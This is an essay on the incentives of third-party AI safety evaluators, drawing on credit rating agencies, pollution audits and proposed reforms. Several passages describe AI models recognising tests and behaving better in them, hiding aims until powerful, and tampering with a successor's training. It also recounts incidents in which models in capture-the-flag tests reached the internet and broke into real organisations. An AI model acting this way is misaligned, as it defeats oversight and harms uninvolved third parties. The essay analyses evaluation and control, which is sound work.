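It may never be clear whether METR was right to call the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The absence of a catastrophe would be consistent with any risk short of certainty, and if one did happen, METR could say that unlikely events sometimes occur. Bond investors can test that excuse by looking at a thousand other bonds with the same grade, but there is no comparable set of cases for METR's verdict.

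But a verdict of this kind usually rests on smaller claims, some of which people can check. For instance, METR's agreement with Anthropic about automated research rested partly on METR's own tests of Opus 4.6. If another tester had shown that the model could do the work of a good researcher, METR's verdict would have lost much of its support without anyone coming to harm.

This protection gets weaker as models improve and mistakes become more dangerous. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the evaluator has to argue that the model would not try to cause harm or that the developer would catch it in time. These verdicts are harder to check, because outsiders can test a released model's abilities but not the developer's internal monitoring, and a model's good behaviour so far is limited evidence of how it would behave in a situation that has not yet arisen.

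### Passing the test

More testing helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of their tests. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 will make that estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

Rating agencies had a similar problem with banks. According to Griffin and Tang's draft, the banks that put CDOs together had free access to the raters' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a grade. To get an AAA grade, a slice had to withstand more losses than the rater's model predicted in its worst scenario. If the model predicted losses of 30 per cent, a slice that could withstand 30.7 per cent would pass. A bank could change the loans or the sizes of the slices until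 the deal just passed.

This made the grade less informative even if the rater applied its model honestly. Suppose the model left out some risk, such as borrowers exaggerating their incomes. Loans with that risk would pay more interest without lowering the grade, so a bank had reason to fill the pool with them. A model that was accurate for loans in general could then be badly wrong about the loans banks chose.

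Banks tuned their securities on purpose. An AI model may behave better in tests without its developer intending it, for example because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that resembled tests. The developer may then be as mistaken as the evaluator, whereas a bank knew what it had put into the pool. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can also tune a model deliberately. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to protect their criteria against such gaming. Keeping the criteria secret would not solve the whole problem, since a model might recognise an unfamiliar test by its artificial setting.

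### Fees now, defaults later

A rater typically collects its main fee when the security is sold, but the evidence about its grade comes later. According to S&P Global Ratings, companies that default do so a median of four years after their first rating. Six of the companies that defaulted in 2024 were first rated investment grade, and they took an average of 17 years to default.

The worst mortgage securities failed quickly. The 2006 deals were only a year or so old when the downgrades began, but the leniency had started earlier. In Griffin and Tang's data, the adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004 and then grew every year, reaching 18 percentage points in 2007. The rater could therefore collect fees for about three years while loosening its standards before the results became obvious. Some securities took much longer to fail. S&P Global China Ratings (2025) reports that most structured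 finance defaults in 2024 were on securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

A boom makes the delay more harmful. In the model by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, a rater does not set out to deceive anyone but decides how much to pay its analysts, and better-paid analysts overlook fewer bad securities. The rater earns a fee only when it gives a good grade, so an overlooked bad security brings in money. If that security defaults, investors abandon the rater for good. It is worth paying for accuracy only if

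δ · p · V > fee

where p is the chance that a bad security defaults, V is the value of the rater's future business and δ is the discount for one period's delay. With a fee of 1, V at 20 and δ at 0.9, the left-hand side is 5.4 if bad securities default 30 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of them default, it falls to 0.9, and the rater gains nothing by hiring better analysts.

In the published version of 2013, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro conclude that ratings are likely to be less accurate when fees are high, defaults are rare and competition for analysts is tough, all of which happen in a boom. In October 2006, when investment banks were offering some rating analysts pay packages of a million dollars, an S&P employee complained in an email that the firm was severely understaffed and on a "downward spiral of morale, analytical leadership/quality and client service". Accuracy falls less if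 the rater expects the boom to last, because a good reputation will then keep earning it high fees.

Two of these conditions seem to apply to AI evaluators, even those that charge nothing. Developers compete with evaluators for people who know how to test frontier models, and they can pay far more than a nonprofit can. As long as no model has caused a catastrophe, an evaluator that does careless work on catastrophic risk is unlikely to be found out.

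### Models that disappear before the evidence arrives

A bond keeps the same terms until it matures, so evidence about its grade can build up for years. AI developers replace their models within months and may change them before then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues want a new assessment whenever the developer updates the system.

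Suppose a hidden fault in a model has a 3 per cent chance of being discovered in each month of use. Over four years, the median time to a corporate default, the chance of discovery is 77 per cent. If the developer withdraws the model after six months, the chance is 17 per cent. The next model may or may not have the same fault.

If a flaw the evaluator missed survives into a new version of the model and causes an accident, the evaluator can truthfully say that it never assessed that version. Narrow verdicts are more honest than broad ones because they cover only what the evaluator examined, but they are harder to hold against the evaluator later. Critics would have to show that the same mistake in the testing method affected both versions.

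Fast turnover means evaluators give more verdicts and so have more chances to be right or wrong. This helps test claims about abilities, because each new model can provide a result within weeks. It does little for claims about catastrophe, since collecting the 331 clean results would take 33 years even at ten new models a year. Rushed evaluators may also make more mistakes, and Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have given evaluators very little time.

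Taking longer over a verdict makes it more reliable but less useful. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could cite months of harmless public use only because it came out in May. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it had to decide whether to release the model.

Harm that happens before release, while only the developer is using the model, would be even harder to trace. No customers can complain and no rival testers can repeat the evaluation, so only the developer's staff and any embedded evaluators could notice. If the model tampered with its successor's training, the public might first see the effects in the successor, and would have little reason to connect them to a favourable verdict on a model it had never used.

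## Would any market survive a catastrophe to punish the evaluator?

Even when a verdict is plainly wrong, an evaluator loses business only if it still has customers and they decide to leave. After 2008 the credit rating agencies still had customers, who knew how bad the ratings had been. What happened next is evidence of how far customers can be relied on to punish an evaluator when the market survives.

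### What the mortgage crisis cost the raters

Moody's revenue fell from $2.26 billion in 2007 to $1.76 billion in 2008, according to its annual reports. Structured finance accounted for most of the fall, mainly because banks had almost stopped creating the securities, not because they had switched to a better rater. By 2011 Moody's revenue was slightly above its 2007 level, and by 2016 it had reached $3.6 billion.

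S&P, Moody's and Fitch also kept about 95 per cent of the market, according to the SEC staff's counts of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s. Borrowers still needed ratings, partly because laws and investment mandates required them.

The legal penalties came much later. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia that it had inflated its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. That was a little over half of its 2014 ratings revenue. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for $864 million, about a quarter of its 2016 revenue and more than its profit for 2007.

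These were large sums, but a manager deciding how to grade a CDO in 2006 had little reason to fear them. With δ at 0.9, as in the earlier examples, a penalty nine years away counts for 39 per cent of its size and one eleven years away for 31 per cent, even if it is certain. The cost also fell on shareholders in 2015 and 2017 rather than on the managers who had collected bonuses during the boom.

There is some evidence that ratings improved. Chu and Rysman (2019) studied commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are pools of loans on offices, shops and hotels. They estimated that raters distorted their grades in favour of issuers less after the crisis than before it. This could be because raters feared another scandal, or because investors had learned to ask more questions.

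The CMBS market also gained several new raters, which gave customers an alternative to the big three, but issuers still chose the rater. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* (2015) reports that issuers had left Fitch off 18 of the 33 deals sold by that July, and that Moody's had rated nothing below the AA slices. Investors demanded higher yields on deals that lacked a major agency's ratings, but issuers kept selling them. Other research on this market found that the newcomers gave higher grades than the established agencies. A rater could therefore lose business in this market without having been lenient, and leniency may have helped its replacement get the work.

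### How S&P won back business it had lost

S&P's experience in this market is the closest thing to an experiment on how punishment affects a rater. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) examines what S&P did after issuers stopped hiring it to rate one type of CMBS.

The trouble began with the ratio of a property's income to its loan payments. A building that earns $1.5 million a year and owes $1 million a year has a ratio of 1.5. In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated this ratio for "fusion" deals, which combine a few large loans with many small ones. The new method tended to require a smaller cushion against losses, but S&P's reports to investors kept showing ratios calculated the old way.

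Investors asked about the method in July 2011. S&P announced a review and the next day withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was almost complete. This delayed the sale for weeks and angered issuers and investors. For more than a year afterwards, nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal.

In September 2012 S&P published new criteria, which some people in the market called lenient, and within weeks JP Morgan hired it again. An earlier draft, *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016), compares S&P's grades with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same slices. From January 2008 to July 2011, the agencies did not disagree about any slice of a fusion deal that S&P rated. After that, S&P's grades were about a tenth of a step higher on average. The difference was between a fifth and a quarter of a step when slices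 that everyone rated AAA were excluded, since those could not have received a higher grade.

S&P was more generous only on large deals and for issuers that sold a lot of CMBS. It did not become more generous on other types of CMBS, where it had kept its business. Its share of fusion deals partly recovered but stayed well below its rivals'.

Baghai and Becker are cautious about what caused the recovery, since S&P may also have cut its prices. They also point out that a tenth of a step is small, so commercial pressure may have only a modest effect on grades. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rater that loses its reputation will regain it by being strict.

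The reputation condition suggests why. The threat of losing customers can keep a rater honest, but a rater that has already lost many of them has less to protect. In the invented case of ordinary corporate bonds, a rater gained 1 from leniency and had an expected loss of 4.86, because its future business was worth 20. If a scandal has already cut that business to 4, the expected loss from another lenient grade falls to 0.97, which is less than the gain. The gain has probably risen too, since a generous grade may bring back a lost client.

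It is also unclear whether the issuers were punishing S&P for its mistake or for correcting it. S&P kept winning deals during the months it used an inconsistent method, then lost them after it stopped to correct the problem and spoiled a sale. Other raters could have concluded that it is safer to keep quiet about a mistake until the deal has closed.

The official penalty came in January 2015, when S&P paid about $58 million to settle the SEC's charges and accepted a one-year ban from rating fusion deals. By then, according to GlobalCapital's *The SEC banned who from rating what?*, S&P's market share was a tenth of its 2007 level, so the ban hardly mattered to issuers or investors.

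### A contained failure: the Irregular incidents

The harm from AI accidents varies much more than the harm from bad bonds, and the smallest accidents are the most like the credit raters' case. If an evaluator's mistake causes limited harm, its clients are still in business and can hire another evaluator. The first public test of whether clients would switch came in the summer of 2026.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the open internet and broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic named Irregular, the commercial firm that had also assessed GPT-5, as the company whose test environment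 was involved.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

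Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Google also reported that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches by all four companies' models were part of the same issue.

Irregular made a careless mistake that affected four of the most important clients an evaluator can have. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), said that keeping models off the internet during such tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Nobody has accused Irregular of calling a dangerous model safe, but an evaluator's reputation is supposed to suffer for careless work as well as biased work.

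The clients treated Irregular gently. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, thanked Irregular for its help and said it looked forward to their joint work on security. It also said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the fault more clearly on Irregular's side, describing a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that it would continue the partnership.

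No client has announced that it dropped Irregular, but it is not publicly known whether the firm lost any work. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told The New York Times in August that it was still working with AI companies on safe ways to test their models (Sheera Frenkel, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, 2026). The best sign that Irregular kept a major client is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its evaluation with OpenAI of a model released in September. But OpenAI may have ordered that work before July, and a client could cut back its orders without telling anyone.

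OpenAI's statement covered a second evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute. In a test that began on 25 July, the institute had deliberately given models internet access without telling them clearly what they could use it for. It found 19 unauthorised actions, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The institute's own security monitoring detected the activity after three days, and its staff contained it within about an hour. At Irregular, the earliest known case went unnoticed for about six months, until a client found the problem. OpenAI thanked both organisations in much the same words and said it looked forward to working with them.

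A developer could thank an evaluator in public and still hire a different one next time, so public politeness proves little. But evaluators gain little by looking for their own mistakes if developers treat those that find them the same as those that don't.

The developers had their own reasons to be lenient. Anthropic had written the instructions that told Claude it was offline, and it admitted that both companies could have checked the connections and test records better. Few firms can replace Irregular, which builds tests that simulate whole companies. Blaming it harshly might also have made other evaluators slower to report their errors, just as the issuers' treatment of S&P in 2011 could have made other raters slower to report theirs. Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering practice of asking how an accident happened without looking for somebody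 to punish. This makes accidents easier to learn from, but it undercuts the theory that fear for their reputations will keep evaluators careful.

Clients may also have contributed to the carelessness. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations and must be finished in 48 to 72 hours. Lahav mentioned time pressure again in November, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). If developers want results within three days, an evaluator that insists on taking a week to check its equipment may lose more work than one that occasionally makes a mistake.

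Irregular waited to publish its own account until its clients had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes", it said. It had told the developers in late July, but the public did not learn of Google's part until September. The organisations whose systems the models broke into had never hired Irregular and had no say in how or when the incidents were disclosed. The first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion.

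The incidents did have consequences. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor, and promised more monitoring and manual review. Anthropic said it would check its outside testers more rigorously, and it signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate. These steps may make future tests safer, but they put new demands on every tester, including those that had kept their models contained.

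### When a disaster discredits everyone

That last effect could be far stronger after a large disaster. Suppose an AI model shuts down a country's hospitals for a week, and an evaluator had reported that its safeguards were sound. Voters and politicians who had never heard of AI evaluators would first learn of them as a group that had failed, and might not care which one had tested the model.

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this situation in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). Outsiders in his model have only patchy information about what each member of a group has done, so they judge a member partly by the record of the whole group. Members of a distrusted group gain little from behaving well, because outsiders distrust them anyway. They may therefore behave badly and keep the group's reputation low. Tirole showed that after a single bout of bad conduct, newcomers to the group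 can face distrust long after the people responsible have gone.

The incentive to be careful comes from the difference between what careful and careless evaluators lose in a scandal. Suppose a careless evaluator loses 80 per cent of its business. If a careful one loses 30 per cent, being careful would have saved the careless evaluator 50 per cent of its business. If a careful one loses 70 per cent, being careful would have saved it only 10 per cent.

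The auditing profession survived the Enron scandal. Arthur Andersen collapsed, but its clients moved to other auditors, and Congress kept relying on audits while tightening the rules. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the new limits on auditors' other business with their clients seem to have worked. If governments responded similarly to an AI disaster, evaluators with clean records could have more work than ever, and one that had warned about the model beforehand would probably become famous.

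But everyone could see who had audited Enron, because one firm had signed its accounts. After an AI disaster, it might be hard to say which evaluator had failed. One might have tested the safeguards, another the model's abilities and a third the developer's monitoring, each with parts of its report removed. After Enron, other companies still published accounts and needed auditors. But if a government responded to an AI disaster by banning frontier AI, every evaluator of frontier models would lose its clients, however careful it had been.

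A shared reputation can also lead a group's members to watch one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. American power companies realised that an accident at any nuclear plant could shut them all down, and before the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells the institute's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

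AI evaluators could set up something similar, perhaps through the AI Evaluator Forum, but they would have weaker reasons than power companies to keep it going. A power company could not move its reactors into another business, whereas people who can test AI models could easily find other jobs if their employer closed.

### Evaluators that could not pay

The threat of a lawsuit might make up for a market that punishes poorly, but a court can take only what the defendant owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that people who can cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care, because they treat every disaster beyond their means as if it cost exactly what they own. They also do too much of the dangerous activity and have less reason to buy insurance, since it would mostly cover losses that victims would otherwise bear.

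Irregular's investors valued it at $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. It could probably compensate the organisations that models broke into during its tests. But an ordinary software failure can already do more damage than Irregular is worth. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, twelve times Irregular's valuation.

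Suppose an extra test costs $1 million and would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster from three in a thousand to two in a thousand. The test prevents $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth running. But if the evaluator has only $450 million to lose, and the law makes it pay for any disaster that follows its verdict, whether or not it was at fault, the test reduces its expected loss by only $450,000. That is less than the test costs, so the evaluator does better by skipping it.

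Shavell found that the problem is smaller if the law makes people pay only when negligent. An evaluator that runs the test then owes nothing. One that skips it expects to lose 0.3% of $450 million, or $1.35 million, which is more than the test costs. An evaluator with $71 million, the amount METR announced in funding commitments, would expect to lose only about $213,000 and would still have no financial reason to run the test.

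These calculations assume that a court would hold the evaluator responsible, but the evaluator did not build or release the model. Its contract may also limit what it has to pay, and if it is a nonprofit, its managers would not lose their own money.

Developers have far more money than evaluators, but they could be judgment-proof too. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and argues that an AI disaster could cost as much or more, far beyond the value of any AI company. He concedes that compulsory insurance would not solve the problem at that scale.

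Investors lost much more on mortgage securities than the rating agencies could have paid, but S&P and Moody's were rich enough to pay their settlements and stay in business. Their penalties were limited mainly by what prosecutors could prove and were willing to accept, whereas a small evaluator's penalty would be limited by how much money it had.

### When nobody is left to react

In the worst case that AI evaluators worry about, a model causes human extinction or a collapse so complete that courts and markets no longer function. In the reputation condition, s is then zero, so it makes no difference how valuable the evaluator's business was or how obvious its mistake is.

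The table compares the penalty for carelessness after failures of different sizes. It assumes that any survivors trace the failure to the evaluator within a year, and that the evaluator's business was worth 20, as before. The other numbers are invented.

| | Contained accident | Disaster that discredits the industry | Civilisational catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a market remains | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
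| Extra share of business that a careless evaluator loses | 0.5 | 0.1 | None |
| Penalty for carelessness | 9.0 | 0.54 | 0 |

The market penalty for an evaluator's carelessness shrinks as the harm grows, when it should increase. An evaluator that cared only about its business would therefore work hard to prevent embarrassing accidents but do very little to prevent the end of the world.

Better detection after the fact, tougher courts and larger fines cannot fix this, because they all depend on someone surviving to carry them out. Fear of smaller failures may help, since the same careful habits can prevent both small failures and catastrophes. An evaluator that checks every connection to avoid a repeat of the Irregular incidents also makes it harder for a dangerous model to escape. But some work matters only for the extreme case, such as checking whether a model would hide its aims until it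 was powerful enough to act on them. An evaluator could drop that work without any risk to its everyday reputation.

The obvious reply is that an evaluator whose lenient verdict led to human extinction would die too, so it should not need the threat of losing customers to make it careful. The raters had no such reason to be careful. When a CDO defaulted, the pension fund that had bought it lost money, but the analyst who had rated it did not. One bad rating among thousands could not bring down the financial system, and probably few people joined Moody's to prevent a financial crisis.

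Self-preservation is a weak motive, however, unless the evaluator thinks its verdict makes a large difference to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an employee would give up $10 million to avoid certain death, and a lenient verdict raises the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Avoiding that added risk is worth $1 to the employee. Even if the increase were one in ten thousand, avoiding it would be worth $1,000, much less than a good contract or a job offer. The developers' own staff would also die in a catastrophe, and if that were enough to make them careful, nobody would need outside evaluators.

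Caring about other people changes the calculation much more. In a world of eight billion people, raising the chance of extinction by one in ten million means 800 deaths on average. Someone who takes that number seriously will not accept that risk to win a contract, whether or not any market survives. This is the strongest reason to expect evaluators who chose the work out of fear of AI to do better than the raters did.

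That motive depends on who does the work and what they believe. Even a kind employee has no deaths to weigh against the contract if they think extinction is impossible. Nonprofits with a few dozen posts to fill can look for people who share their fears, but consulting firms that train large numbers of staff for the same work will have to hire many people who see it as just a job.

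## Which repairs proposed for rating agencies would work for AI evaluators?

Regulators can change how much an evaluator gains or loses by being lenient, even though they cannot make every evaluator hire people who fear a catastrophe. After the mortgage crisis, reformers proposed several ways to do this for credit rating agencies. The reputation condition, g ≤ q · s · λ · δ^T · V, helps to compare them. A reform can lower the gain from leniency (g) or shorten the delay before punishment (T). It can also raise the chance of discovery (q), the chance that a market remains (s), the share of business lost (λ) or the value of future business (V). A reform that changes none of these terms does not change a self-interested evaluator's incentives, and some reforms improve one term but worsen another.

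### Taking the choice of rater away from issuers

The most direct way to reduce g is to stop issuers from choosing the rater, because a rater then wins no business by pleasing them. In 2010 Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed this for structured finance in an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act. An independent board would choose which agency gave each new security its initial rating. Most of its members would be investors, such as managers of pension funds and university endowments, who lose money when ratings are wrong. The board would at first consider each agency's capacity and expertise, and later also how accurate its ratings had been. In a speech to the Senate, *Credit Rating Agencies*, Franken (2013) described the change as replacing "pay-for-play" with pay for performance.

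The Senate passed the amendment by a large majority, but the final Act left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to study the idea first. The study covered whether a public or private utility, or a self-regulatory body, could assign raters, according to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*. The resulting report, from December 2012, had three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to an existing data-sharing rule, and other ways of paying raters. The SEC endorsed none of them and recommended a roundtable. At the roundtable in May 2013, an S&P representative argued that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. When Franken gave his speech two months later, the SEC had not proposed a rule, and issuers were still choosing their raters.

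The SEC had tried to raise q instead with Rule 17g-5, the data-sharing rule. The rule let other agencies see the data behind a rating and publish their own ratings, which might expose an inflated grade. By the time of the report, they had produced only one or two such ratings. They earned no fee for this work, and SEC commissioner Troy Paredes observed that publishing harsh, unrequested ratings may not be the best way to win business from issuers.

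An assignment board would also have to judge the raters. It could avoid this by assigning work by lottery, but that would remove the punishment for bad ratings as well as the reward for lenient ones. In the invented structured finance case, a rater gained 3 from leniency and expected to lose 1.31. Suppose a lottery cuts the gain to 0.3, the value of the analysts' time that a careless rating saves. If every rater gets the same share of the work whatever its record, λ and the expected loss are both zero, so a rater still gains by being careless. If the board instead took away half the business of any rater it caught, the expected loss would be 3.28.

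To do that, the board would need better evidence than investors had. AAA slices of CDOs had a good record until 2007, so a board that judged the big three in 2006 by defaults alone would have found little fault with any of them. It could have learned more by comparing grades with the raters' own models, as Griffin and Tang later did.

### An experiment with pollution audits

The Franken-Wicker plan was never tried, but a similar one was tested in another industry. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India.

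Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the air and waste water. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but judging by their prices, many were apparently not doing the work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000.

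The study covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The economists randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- A lottery gave each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
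- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges took repeat readings at some of those factories too, without warning the auditors, so that the economists could check both groups' reports. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of it.

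| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Lottery chose and fund paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, only 7 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles were above the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have invented figures good enough to pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

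Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories the lottery had assigned them. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up. They also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, compared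 with under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The economists tentatively estimate that the reform had a gross cost of $1,300 per factory and a gross benefit of $7,300. They could not tell which of the four parts mattered most, and they think the parts depend on one another. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and changed nothing if there had been no surprise checks, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought them clients if they had not been assigned to factories.

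The bonuses probably helped, since auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution levels when the bonuses began. But the bonuses were too small to have worked alone. Doing the audit properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid. Auditors who took the measurements presumably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

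The regulator later adopted the main changes. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, reports that in 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and that they introduced these changes in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also describes 2015 guidelines that require random assignment. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might fade over time, for example if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

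### Which parts need a measurable truth?

Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would lower g whatever they examine, so both repairs could apply to any AI evaluation. Surprise checks raise q and reduce T to days. But surprise checks and accuracy bonuses both require something that a second person can measure again, such as the amount of a pollutant leaving a pipe or the share of dangerous requests that a model's safeguards block. A checker could repeat a fifth of an evaluator's safeguard tests and adjust the evaluator's pay according to how well the results agreed.

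Nobody can check an estimate of the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe by measuring it again, but an overseer could plant a fault and see whether the evaluator reports it. For example, the overseer could give the evaluator a model trained to pursue a hidden aim, without saying that it was a test. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks what the employee reports. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding tests of competence among evaluators' routine work where feasible.

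If an evaluator missed the planted fault, or found it and played it down, the overseer would learn of the evaluator's weakness without anyone being harmed. But an overseer can plant only faults that it knows how to build, and a real model might fail in some other way. An embedded evaluator would also be hard to fool, because it can see where a model came from and talk to the people who trained it.

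A lottery is also harder to run for AI evaluators. Gujarat's scheme began with 42 audit firms that all took the same kinds of readings. There are far fewer frontier AI evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery might assign virologists to test a model for deception. Whoever assigns evaluators will have to consider their skills, which takes the kind of judgement the Franken-Wicker board would have needed.

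### A common fund for AI evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI that combines assignment, central payment and checks. A law would require frontier developers to pay into a fund in advance, with fees scaled to the amount and complexity of the work. A separately governed fund administrator would then hire approved private verifiers (IVOs). IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee would compare prices only among bidders that met its standards for expertise and security. A developer could object to an IVO over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the IVO's qualifications, but could not choose its own.

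The administrator would pay for completed stages of the work, such as delivering the evidence, without needing to see the findings. An IVO's fee would not depend on whether the result was favourable or how many failures it found, so the fee would give it no reason to favour a developer or exaggerate a danger.

The levy could be small. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue would pay $40 million a year, more than half of METR's $71 million in funding commitments.

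Kalkar and colleagues also avoid the weakness of a pure lottery. An oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with the highest-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the IVO would have to do more analysis or testing at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. These rules would raise q, and also λ because the reviews would influence who got the next job.

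The precedents are only partly comparable. American public companies pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still hire their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but a government agency makes the decision. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts, but the board relies on Meta to refill the trust. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

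A common fund would also not stop evaluators from gaining in other ways by pleasing a developer, such as by getting a job there or a contract to sell it software. It wouldn't give them access to the developer's models and records either. To secure access, Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitration authority that could make binding decisions on disputes, and this may matter more to an embedded evaluator than who pays its fee. Whoever controlled the fund would also gain some of the influence that developers have now. A government that wanted its companies to release models quickly could appoint an administrator who favoured undemanding evaluators.

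### Auditing the auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged the field to make progress on alternative ways of paying evaluators by the end of the year, but they thought the evidence too limited to recommend one. Their main remedy is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit and inspect evaluators, fine those that seriously broke the rules and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

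A government would have the final say on the standards, but the body could pay more than a government department and so compete for scarce experts. Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government could capture the body.

Inspectors could test an evaluation by having a second evaluator repeat it with the same access. This would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's surprise visits, and it could expose a lenient verdict before any catastrophe. In the invented example, the unpaid evaluator of catastrophic risk gained 0.2 from leniency and expected to lose only 0.11. Suppose inspectors examine one evaluation in five within a year and recognise half of the lenient verdicts they see. Then q is 0.1, s is 1 and T is 1. With λ still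 at 0.5 and V at 20, the expected loss is 0.9, more than four times the gain. If they recognise only one lenient verdict in ten, the expected loss falls to 0.18, which is less than the gain.

The repair therefore depends on what inspectors can recognise. They can discover that an evaluator skipped a test, left out a worrying result or drew a conclusion that its evidence did not support. METR did not need to know the true risk to see that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence. But inspectors cannot determine whether "very low" was the right description of a catastrophic risk. If they share one of the evaluator's mistaken assumptions, they will repeat its mistake.

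Weil objects that a government able to judge private verifiers would hardly need them. This objection has less force against inspections, because checking a sample of evaluations takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them. It still applies to the hardest judgements, where the inspectors would need to be at least as skilled as the people they inspected.

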